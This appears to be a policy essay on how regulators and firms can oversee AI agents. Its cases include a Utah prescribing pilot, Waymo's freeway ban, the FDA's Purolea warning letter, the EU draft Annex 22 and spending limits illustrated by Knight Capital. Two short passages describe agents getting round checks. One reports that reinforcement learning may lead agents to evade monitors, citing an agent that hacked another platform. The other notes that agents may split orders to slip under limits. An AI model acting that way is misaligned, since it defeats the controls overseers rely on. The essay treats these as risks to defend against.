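A regulator that is unsure about an AI system can permit it in stages. In October 2026, a pilot began in Utah that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages over which the physician's role shrinks.

| Stage | Size | What the physician does |
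|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest of the pilot | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot is also limited to adults and to treatments applied to the skin, and it excludes severe acne. According to Nolla, the system can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. A bad choice can still harm someone, but the system cannot invent a treatment or prescribe a dangerous pill.

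The legal basis is a contract in which the state temporarily relaxes some of its rules. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the relief lasts twelve months and applies only to the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, or advertise the agreement as a state endorsement.

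The stages let Utah gather evidence while few patients are exposed, but a first stage with no mistakes would be better evidence against frequent mistakes than against rare ones. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake for one patient in every 500, and the physician always spots it. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82%. Even among 500 patients, the chance of seeing none is about 37%.

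Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians also disagree with one another, and the figure does not separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones. Independent assessment would help, and Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah has brought in outside evaluators.

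Utah's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that the state can relax its own laws but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether the law lets an AI tool prescribe at all. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, calls the state's programme controversial.

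Utah now wants to put more of these limits into law. Its AI office published a draft on 24 November 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. The draft sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider has decided.
- A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later.
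- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. Under the draft, a check also does not count as meaningful review if it covers only a sample or comes after the patient has received the result. By that definition, the acne pilot has meaningful review only in its first stage. The later checks may still catch a pattern of errors, but they cannot protect the patient who receives a wrong prescription.

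### Permission narrowed after events

A regulator can also withdraw part of a permission. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

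California acted even though Waymo's overall safety record was good. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should generally expect an AI system to perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. Waymo may well meet that standard on average, but regulators can learn little from an average over millions of miles about how the cars behave at a freeway closure.

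A regulator could restrict a business agent in the same way, for example by letting it order goods but not pay for them. But the regulator would first have to find out that something was wrong. A car in a closed lane is easy to notice, while a wrong tariff code among thousands of correct ones may go unnoticed for years.

### What a single breach can teach

Reed and colleagues argue that AI autonomy undermines supervision both before and after a failure. Before a firm starts using an agent, the regulator needs to know how the agent might act to judge whether the firm has guarded against the risks. After a breach, the regulator needs to know the cause to judge whether the firm's remedy will work. Both are hard to establish because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and its own explanations are unreliable.

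Regulators also normally learn from one firm's failure and warn the others. If a clerk underpays duty because a form is confusing, the customs authority can change the form or alert every importer. Reed and colleagues think this works badly for agents, because regulators can infer little from a single breach about whether the same service, or a similar one, will act that way again.

This argument is persuasive for single breaches but less so for many. Several Waymo cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared weakness that a regulator can act on without understanding the software. Reed and colleagues themselves warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike. If they do, failures in one firm's agent can help predict failures in another's.

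Regulators could learn more from error rates than from studying each error closely. Suppose agents from one supplier misstate three customs entries in every 1,000, and agents from another misstate one. With 1,000 entries from each, the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 from each, there would be thirty errors against ten, and the customs authority would have good reason to inspect the first supplier's customers more often. But it would need reliable records from many firms, and firms may have reasons not to keep them.

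### How monitoring can count against a firm

A firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence of its own breaches. Reed and colleagues argue that minimal monitoring lets a firm plausibly claim ignorance, while rigorous monitoring removes that excuse and creates a duty to intervene. Monitoring may also alert the firm too late to prevent a harm, yet still make the firm responsible for it.

Suppose the medicines importer starts checking its agent's customs data every week and finds 300 entries with the wrong value. Before the checks, it could say it had no reason to suspect a problem. Now it has to correct the entries, possibly pay more duty and explain why it did not look sooner. A competitor that uses the same agent but does not check the data avoids all of this, at least until an inspection.

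Evidence gathered for one regulator can also lead to action by another. Reed and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that finds bias during monitoring that the FCA requires. The finding could expose the firm to action under financial rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act at the same time. Article 26(5) of the Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk.

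Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence under some laws. European data protection law requires an organisation to show that it has complied, so a firm without records may already be in breach. The Dutch tax authority argued that a poorly understood model, rather than a person, had discriminated against benefit applicants, but the data protection regulator rejected this. The incentive to avoid finding out is probably strongest where the law requires only reasonable care, because a firm can say it could not have known.

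Regulators can reduce this incentive through how they set penalties. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator considers whether a firm reported its own breach and helped to put it right. A customs authority could similarly charge the importer the missing duty but waive the penalty for errors the importer found itself. It would need to keep full penalties for firms that found errors and hid them, so that the waiver did not reward concealment.

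Monitoring also has technical limits. Reed and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, may lead an agent to get around monitors and other safeguards. They cite a July 2026 newspaper report about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform. Regulators should therefore be cautious about monitoring that relies mainly on what the agent reports about itself.

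### When many agents act alike

Some dangers do not appear in any one firm's records. Reed and colleagues explain that agents trained on overlapping data and built on similar models may arrive at the same strategy without contact between their owners. In financial markets, this could make many firms buy or sell at once and move prices very quickly.

People can act alike without planning to, as when depositors run on a bank or shoppers empty the shelves before a storm. Reed and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast between people and agents when they describe correlated human behaviour as always intentional. But agents could make such episodes faster, and the variety of human opinion that normally slows these episodes may be missing if most firms rent the same few models.

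The same could happen with regulated goods. Suppose ten wholesalers each keep six weeks' supply of an antibiotic, and a rumour of shortage leads all their agents to aim for nine. If every agent orders the extra three weeks' supply on top of its usual order in the same week, manufacturers face four times their normal demand, and the shortage becomes real. Each wholesaler could still show its regulator that its own agent had made a sensible decision.

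The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines financial policy and regulators, recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the end of 2026. A stress test checks whether firms would cope with an imagined crisis. To test agents, the regulator could give many firms' systems the same bad news in a simulated market and see how many traded in the same direction. Testing each firm separately would miss the danger, which comes from their combined orders.

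Stress tests are probably the best available remedy for this risk, though they depend on someone imagining the right crisis. An agent may also respond differently to the same news each time, so the regulator would have to run each scenario many times. If the agents nearly always reacted together, the regulator could require some firms to order more slowly or use a different model. Outside finance, there may be no regulator with the power to order such a test, and ten medicine wholesalers are unlikely to organise one themselves.

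### Better ways to check

Live testing lets a firm use an agent under a regulator's observation before releasing it widely. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA offers a sandbox, or protected test environment, to firms that are still experimenting, and live testing to those ready to launch. The FCA drew on both for *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, so other firms can learn from the tests.

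Live testing can reveal problems a written risk assessment would miss, because real customers and suppliers behave in ways nobody planned for. But the test only assesses the agent as it was at the time. The developer may update the model a month later, and the agent's behaviour can drift as it gathers experience. The FCA says it will keep assessing agent services as they change, which is essential if the original test is to remain useful.

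Incident reports cover what happens after launch. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious breaches, but an ordinary purchasing agent may fall outside the rules for high-risk systems, and many of its errors would never reach a regulator. Reports can also be incomplete. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed the first year of online safety risk assessments, it found that many companies had left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible. Firms have even more reason to be vague when reporting an accident than when assessing a risk.

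A regulator may learn more from the suppliers. A British regime that began in 2025 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year, test its response to simulated disruptions and undergo an annual review. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the first major AI providers to come under the regime by the end of the year.

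This is a sensible response to the danger that one model or cloud company could stop working and halt hundreds of firms, but it is less suited to a model that keeps working and makes bad decisions. Many of the suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object to British supervision. The regime also covers only finance, so the company that provides the importer's agent could supply every medicine wholesaler in the country without coming under it.

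Reed and colleagues also want regulators to monitor AI systems in operation, with access to logs and test results and perhaps the power to suspend a system. No regulator has enough staff to do this by hand. The FCA plans to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

Automated supervision could pick up small, scattered errors that human inspectors miss, as well as patterns across many firms. But the regulator would then have to explain its software's decisions. A firm that has to stop trading because the FCA's software raised an alarm will want to know why, and the software's explanation may be no more reliable than one from the firm's agent. The supervising system might also miss the same errors as the agents it monitors if they all use the same underlying model.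 For now, such systems are best used to flag cases for human inspectors to examine.

### Who holds regulators to account

Regulators may permit too much or too little, and they answer for it in different ways. The FCA answers mainly to Parliament, where the Treasury Committee can question its leaders and publish criticism. Parliament also decides which activities need authorisation, so it is responsible if a harmful kind of agent is allowed to operate without it, while the FCA is responsible for how it uses its powers.

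A company that the FCA refuses to authorise can challenge the decision before a tribunal. People harmed by a firm that the FCA should have stopped have less recourse, because the law protects the FCA from most claims for damages. After the investment company London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, an independent investigation strongly criticised the FCA's supervision of it. The government then used public money to compensate many investors.

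Utah's AI office is part of the state's Department of Commerce and gets its powers from the legislature. Under the office's agreement with Nolla, patients can still seek remedies from the company under any law that the state has not waived, but they gain no new claim against the state for allowing the pilot. Unless a federal agency steps in, their protection against a careless regulator therefore depends mostly on the legislators who will consider the draft law in 2027.

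Both regulators also have reasons to grant permission. The director of Utah's AI office describes its work as supporting innovative AI while putting public health and patient safety first, and the FCA says its approach to AI supports growth and competitiveness. These aims are reasonable, but companies seeking permission can make their case through lawyers and regular meetings with officials. Future victims can't do the same because they don't yet know they will be harmed.

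Excessive caution also harms people, and they are even harder to identify. A patient might wait months to see a dermatologist because no regulator would let an AI system prescribe a cream. That patient has no decision to appeal and may never learn that regulators had a choice.

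## Who may release a batch or a shipment of goods

A firm licensed to make or sell medicines still needs someone to decide that each batch, the quantity made in one production run, is fit to leave its control. The industry calls this decision release. A mistake caught before release wastes the firm's time and some stock, but after release the faulty medicine may already be in several hundred pharmacies.

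AI agents can do much of the paperwork before release, such as writing procedures and comparing test results with limits. American and European regulators both want a person to be responsible for the result, but they differ on what AI may do before that person signs. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised a manufacturer for not reviewing AI-written documents, which implies that it might have accepted reviewed ones. A 2025 European draft would keep the same kind of AI out of critical manufacturing work.

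### Records and goods

An agent that handles goods works only on a description of them, whereas an agent that makes payments works directly on the money, because a bank balance is itself a record. The stock system shows 700 packs of the antibiotic, so the medicines importer's agent treats that as the number in the warehouse. The true number may be lower if a delivery arrived short, a worker put a carton on the wrong shelf, or someone threw away damaged packs without recording it.

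Suppose the record shows 700 packs but the shelf holds only 300. Pharmacies buy 100 a week, the agent reorders when the record falls to 600, and a delivery takes four weeks. The agent places its order after one week, the shelf is empty after three, and the new packs arrive after five. For two weeks the importer has no antibiotic, although the agent followed its instructions and the record still shows 400 packs. A buyer who worked in the building might have noticed at the start that stock was low.

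Mismatches like this are common, at least in shops. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), DeHoratius and Raman examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Many of the errors may have been small, and a medicines warehouse that tracks batch numbers should have more accurate records. But even a much lower error rate matters when an agent reorders thousands of products without seeing any of them.

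A record with the right number of packs can also be wrong about their condition. The carrier's system may show an on-time delivery even if the pallet stood in the sun for an afternoon. Temperature loggers help, although one in the middle of a pallet is a poor guide to the temperature of the boxes at the edge. Counterfeit packs can arrive with perfect paperwork. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to finish guidance by the end of 2026 on how wholesalers should assess the risk of falsified medicines, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026).

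Errors in medicines can take years to surface. In 2012 a Chinese manufacturer changed how it made valsartan, the active ingredient in some blood-pressure tablets. The new process created a probable carcinogen that the routine tests were not designed to find. Regulators began recalling the tablets only in 2018, which could not help patients who had already taken them. An agent that compared test results with limits would have passed those batches, as people did.

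### From specification to release

A defective tablet can look the same as a good one, so manufacturers gather evidence about a batch before they release it. An AI agent could help throughout this process, but its errors could also go undetected at any step.

| Step | What the firm does | How an agent's error could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the tests and limits that define an acceptable product, and writes standing instructions for making it | The agent leaves out a necessary test, so no batch can ever fail it |
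| Batch record | Records the materials, quantities and times for one batch | The agent fills a gap with the planned figure instead of the measured one |
| Testing | Tests the ingredients before use and a sample of the finished batch | The agent accepts a supplier's certificate that nobody has ever checked |
| Quality review | Has its quality unit read the record and investigate anything unusual | The agent's summary omits a fault in the process |
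| Release | Approves or rejects the batch | The person who approves it has read only the summary |

An error in the specification is probably the worst of these, because every later step measures the batch against it. The firm also has to validate its process, which means gathering evidence that the process reliably makes products that meet the specification. Final testing can't replace validation, because a laboratory usually destroys the tablets it tests and so can test only a few. If one tablet in a thousand is faulty, a laboratory that tests thirty has about a 97% chance of finding nothing wrong.

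American rules give the power to approve or reject a batch to the firm's quality unit, which may be a department or a single person. In the EU, a named individual takes the last step before release. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's general law on medicines, a manufacturer or importer must have at least one "qualified person" with a relevant university education and practical experience. The qualified person certifies in a register that the firm made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. A batch from outside the EU normally also needs a fresh set of tests after import, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

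An AI agent cannot be a qualified person, for much the same reason it cannot be a customs broker. But a qualified person seldom watches production and cannot repeat all the tests, so the certificate depends heavily on records and on other people's work. This dependence will grow if firms make medicines at many small sites. A British inspector told a conference in April 2026 that the qualified person would then have to ensure that every part of the network met the requirements (Potter, *Innovating Regulation*). If agents write the records at those sites, the qualified person's signature will not make the records more accurate.

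### What the FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the plant in October 2025 and set out its findings in *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026). The company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records (the standing instructions for making a product).

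Nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The FDA wrote that a firm using AI in this way must make sure the documents are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a federal regulation that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

The company had also distributed its drugs without validating the process, which the FDA treated as a breach of 21 CFR 211.100. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner said the company had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. The FDA did not accept this excuse and listed it under "overreliance" on AI.

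The owner's explanation shows why omissions are hard to catch. A reviewer who checks each sentence of a procedure against the regulations can still miss a requirement that the procedure leaves out. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. If so, a review by the same staff would have achieved little.

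If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, the FDA requires an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The consultant may well matter more, since the review depends on a reviewer who already knows the rules.

Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The company released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It had not adequately tested ingredients at risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. It also sold remedies for shingles and genital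 herpes that the FDA had never approved.

AI-written procedures may have contributed to the missing tests, but the FDA did not make that connection or quote any errors from the documents. Richardson called the documents "completely inaccurate", which goes further than the letter. The FDA also described the software as "AI agents", although it reported only that the software drafted documents and gave advice. People at Purolea ran the plant and released the products. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat an agent that released a batch itself, though a regulator that objects to unreviewed documents would be very unlikely to accept an unreviewed release.

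By April 2026 Purolea had stopped production, but some products made under its AI-written procedures were still in distribution and had not expired. Purolea could replace the procedures in a few weeks, but it no longer controlled those products. The FDA told the company to explain how it would verify them, and to confirm that it would act quickly, for instance through a recall, if complaints or tests revealed poor quality.

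The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted there, regards it as the first to discuss in detail good practice and possible flaws when firms use AI in quality systems. That description seems fair, but it is one consultant's reading. The FDA relied on a rule from 1978, so the legal duty was not new. At the conference that Potter reported, an FDA official said the main lesson was the need for human intervention and ultimate human responsibility, and an EMA official added that normal manufacturing rules still apply.

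### The European draft

In July 2025, regulators published a draft of a new annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). EMA's inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, so it could influence rules well beyond the EU.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). A camera system that rejects cracked tablets could qualify. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may be used for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

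The firm must test even an acceptable model on data that played no part in its development, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. When the model's confidence is very low, the firm should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a guess. If the model or the process later changes, the firm must consider testing the model again.

Under clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22, a firm may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the reviews and may have to review or test every output. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published by Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari thinks firms will find monitoring people harder than testing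 software, because they have far less practice at it.

Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft never uses the word "agent". An agent built on a language model is still generative AI, so the draft would keep it out of critical work. It is less clear whether writing a specification, as Purolea's agents did, counts as critical. A specification defines what good quality is, which suggests that writing one is critical, but a manufacturer could reply that a draft specification has no direct impact until a person approves it. If writing specifications is critical, Europe would rule out a use of AI that the FDA would permit after human review.

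Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector whose team is revising the draft, said in a talk that even some health authorities had misunderstood the word "critical", according to a summary by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*. His team was considering a criterion based on high impact and low detectability. Omitting a test from a specification would meet both conditions, because it could harm many patients and no failed result would reveal the omission.

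### Banning a technology or judging a use

The case for a ban begins with Alstrup's concern that language models state false information confidently and tend to answer when they should admit uncertainty. He described three options: keep the ban, allow the models with human review, or rely on technical safeguards. Human reviewers, however, become less watchful when the output is usually right.

Drapeau opposes the idea that everything depends on the ban, but his article contains some of the best arguments for one. He shows that several of the draft's ordinary controls do not work on a large language model:

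- The manufacturer often cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot prove that the model has not already seen the test cases. A good score may reflect memory.
- The draft asks firms to record which features of the test data led to each decision, and a language model's own explanations are too unreliable for that.
- The probability that the model gives to a word is not the probability that the statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold may fail to catch a confident mistake.
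- The supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing, so the manufacturer will not know when to consider a new test.

A ban is also easier to enforce. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a plant uses a language model to approve test results, but judging whether the plant's safeguards work could take weeks and require expertise that few inspectorates have.

However, the draft's two conditions measure reliability poorly. A manufacturer could download a language model, freeze it and set it to always choose the most probable next word. The model would then be static and, with careful engineering, deterministic, yet it could still give the same false answer every day. The draft would exclude this model anyway, but only because it names language models separately. This suggests that the real objection is to unreliable answers, which a rule could address directly.

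Drapeau notes that manufacturers have always depended on staff who, like AI systems, may reach different conclusions from the same information, and on biological tests whose results vary. They manage this variation by setting limits, training people for particular tasks and checking their performance. He proposes that firms similarly approve a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of these changes.

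The comparison with people has limits. Two inspectors will usually make different mistakes, so one may catch the other's, while a model installed at twenty plants can repeat the same mistake at all of them. A person who is unsure can also refuse to sign. A firm therefore needs stronger evidence before it trusts a model with a decision that it already entrusts to trained staff, though these differences do not justify a ban on every critical use.

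Bhandari's experience with one client supports judging each use separately. The client, a European drug company, had built an AI tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk rating, which the quality team then approved. At one site, the tool rated every problem medium or low. It had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site only did packaging. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated the problem too low, and some of these problems should have been rated high.

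The people who approved each rating had found it plausible, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared several months of results by site. The tool worked only from the words in reports, much as a purchasing agent works from stock records. A rule requiring repeatable output would not have helped, because the low ratings were consistent. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

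Judging by risk therefore seems better in principle, but it needs information many firms lack. The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured how often their staff get that process wrong. A firm that does not know its own error rate can easily persuade itself that the AI is an improvement. Until firms have those figures, there is a good case for keeping the ban on some uses and relaxing it for others.

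A sensible rule would limit generative AI to tasks where someone could detect an error before release. Drapeau contrasts an AI system that finds and summarises old reports for an investigator with one that decides what caused a fault. The investigator can check the summary against the old reports. But if a model fills in a missing measurement in a batch record, the qualified person sees an ordinary number and has no reason to question it. For now, generative AI should probably not be used for tasks such as diagnosing faults or filling in missing measurements, even if a person signs the final certificate.

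### Where the draft stands

Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many respondents to the consultation objected to banning a technology outright. EMA (2026) recorded industry's request to allow generative AI in critical work under a strong risk-management framework. EMA counted about 1,300 comments on the draft, while McGhee gives a figure of 5,600, which may include comments on two related documents open for consultation at the same time.

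EMA has taken the objections seriously. In a May 2026 interview, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said the drafting group had to decide whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether its output was deterministic (Cuddy and O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). A workshop followed on 30 June and 1 July. In its questions for experts, published in *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how well safeguards can stop AI from inventing data, who controls those safeguards when the AI runs on a supplier's computers, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

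The annex has been delayed. EMA's work plan called for the final text to reach the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and in February EMA still expected to publish it by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. On 4 November 2026 the annex was still a consultation draft, as Bhandari noted, so its exclusion of generative AI was only a proposal. Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow the existing guidelines on computerised systems, and a qualified person must still certify every batch.

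## Limits on what an agent can spend, trade or commit

A qualified person can certify medicines batch by batch because a factory releases only so many batches. Orders and payments are far more numerous, so few firms could have a senior manager sign each one. Firms dealt with this long before AI by delegating authority, which means letting junior staff commit the firm's money within set limits. A firm can set similar limits for an AI agent. But software works much faster than a clerk, so the firm also has to limit how fast the agent acts and how much it commits in total.

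### Delegated authority

In most companies, the power to commit the company's money starts with the board of directors. The board passes much of it to the chief executive, who passes smaller portions to managers, usually in a written schedule. At the medicines importer, a buyer might order up to $5,000 of stock without further approval, the purchasing manager up to $50,000 and the finance director up to $500,000, while larger orders go to the board. These approval thresholds let senior people concentrate on the few decisions that could do serious damage.

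Firms also separate duties, so that nobody controls a whole purchase. One person approves the supplier, another places the order, a third counts the goods on arrival, and a fourth, in the accounts department, pays only if the order, the count and the invoice agree. A buyer who invents a supplier then needs an accomplice in the warehouse, and colleagues have a good chance of catching a buyer who orders ten times too much by mistake.

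An AI agent that can order, pay and update the stock records removes this separation. The importer can restore some of it by denying the ordering agent access to the bank account and paying only for goods a warehouse worker has counted. It could also have a second agent approve the first one's orders, but two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

A schedule written for people also depends on how people behave. A buyer with a $5,000 threshold might place ten orders a day, and would stop to ask questions long before placing 300 in 15 minutes. The schedule needs no limit on speed because no buyer could work that fast.

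### From thresholds to software limits

A limit on an agent's spending belongs in the bank, the payment card or the purchasing system, which refuses any order over the limit, whatever the agent has decided. The agent must have no way to change the limit. An instruction to the agent does not enforce a limit. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Anthropic's instructions for its office vending machine, which told Claude roughly how many products the machine held and asked it not to order far more than that. Claude could still have misread the instruction or forgotten it.

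| Limit | Example for the importer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No order above $5,000 | The agent places hundreds of smaller orders |
| In total | No more than $100,000 in any 24 hours | The agent wastes $100,000 a day |
| By counterparty | Approved suppliers only, with at most $40,000 to each | The agent orders the wrong goods from the right supplier |
| By speed | No more than two orders a minute | A slow error continues for weeks |
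| By type | Listed medicines only, with no loans, leases or price guarantees | The agent orders the wrong quantity of a listed medicine |

The importer also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. If the system only refuses the order, the agent keeps running and may look for another way to buy the goods. An automatic stop cancels any orders that suppliers have not yet accepted and suspends the agent until a named person restarts it. This is safer for the most important limits, but a stopped agent can leave pharmacies without medicine, so the importer needs a buyer who can take over.

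### How much an agent can lose

Exposure is the largest loss a firm can suffer before someone notices an agent's error and stops it. A firm can estimate it from three numbers:

exposure = transactions per minute × value of each transaction × minutes to detect and stop

If the firm also enforces a total limit, its exposure is whichever is smaller, the result of this multiplication or the limit.

Suppose the importer's agent misreads a stock file and starts placing 20 orders a minute at $5,000 each. Staff take 15 minutes to notice and shut it down. The exposure is 20 × $5,000 × 15, or $1.5 million. With a total limit of $100,000 and an automatic stop, the purchasing system accepts the first 20 orders, then refuses the rest and suspends the agent after one minute. The loss stays at $100,000 even if nobody notices for days. Without the stop, a limit of $100,000 in any 24 hours would let the agent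 spend another $100,000 each day.

Slowing the agent to two orders a minute would cut the exposure to $150,000, while halving the response time instead would cut it to $750,000. Both measures still depend on someone noticing the error, so a total limit with an automatic stop is the most valuable of these controls. The response time must also include the time needed to find someone with the power to shut the agent down.

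The formula counts everything the importer spends as a loss. The importer could probably cancel some orders and resell some of the medicine. But it could also lose more than the purchase price if it has to store or destroy the surplus, or if the agent has signed a contract whose cost depends on future prices.

Slow errors can also become expensive. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) describes a failed Amazon project that used a Claude model to match information about authors with product listings. Amazon took five months to notice the overrun. If spending was even over that time, it was about $12,000 a day, or roughly $8 a minute. No sensible limit on spending per minute would have caught this, but a monthly budget with an automatic stop could have. A limit on purchases would not have covered the cost, because the money went on the AI project itself.

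### How an agent can get past a limit

A limit on the size of each order does not limit the number of orders. In the importer's example, each of the 300 orders was for $5,000, so a per-order limit of $5,000 would have allowed them all.

Lowering the limit may not help, because an agent can split an order into smaller ones that each fall under it. Employees sometimes do this to avoid asking for a signature, and auditors look for it. An agent might do it without intending to evade control. If the system refuses an $8,000 order, the agent still has to fill the shelf, and two orders of $4,000 will do that.

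A total limit catches split orders, but only if it covers everything the agents commit. Poorly drafted totals leave several gaps:

- If each agent has its own limit of $100,000, five agents can spend $500,000. An agent that can create sub-agents may be able to multiply its own allowance.
- If the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100,000 just before and another $100,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this.
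- If the total covers only completed payments, an agent can order $1 million of stock before the first invoice arrives.
- If the total subtracts expected refunds, $500,000 of purchases and $450,000 of returns appear as $50,000, although some refunds may never come.
- If two agents check the total at the same moment, both may find $10,000 left and both may spend it.

The importer can close most of these gaps by keeping one shared total and reserving money against it before an order leaves the firm. A prepaid account works similarly because two agents cannot spend the same dollar. However, it limits only cash, so an agent can still promise to pay later. Whether a supplier could enforce that promise depends on how the law attributes the agent's acts, and the supplier may want proof of the agent's authority before accepting it.

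### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after its trading software ran out of control for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a routine software update.

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

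From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.

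Knight could have found the problem before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and about four million trades. Knight bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares by mistake and sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. Knight had no emergency procedure for when to disconnect the router, so staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

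Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unexplained trades, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about a second.

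The case also shows the danger of offsetting purchases against sales when applying a limit. Knight's purchases and sales totalled $6.65 billion but differed by only $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have counted about 5% of the trading. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, although at worse prices, so its final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion.

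Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks continued to use test data in the live market after a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

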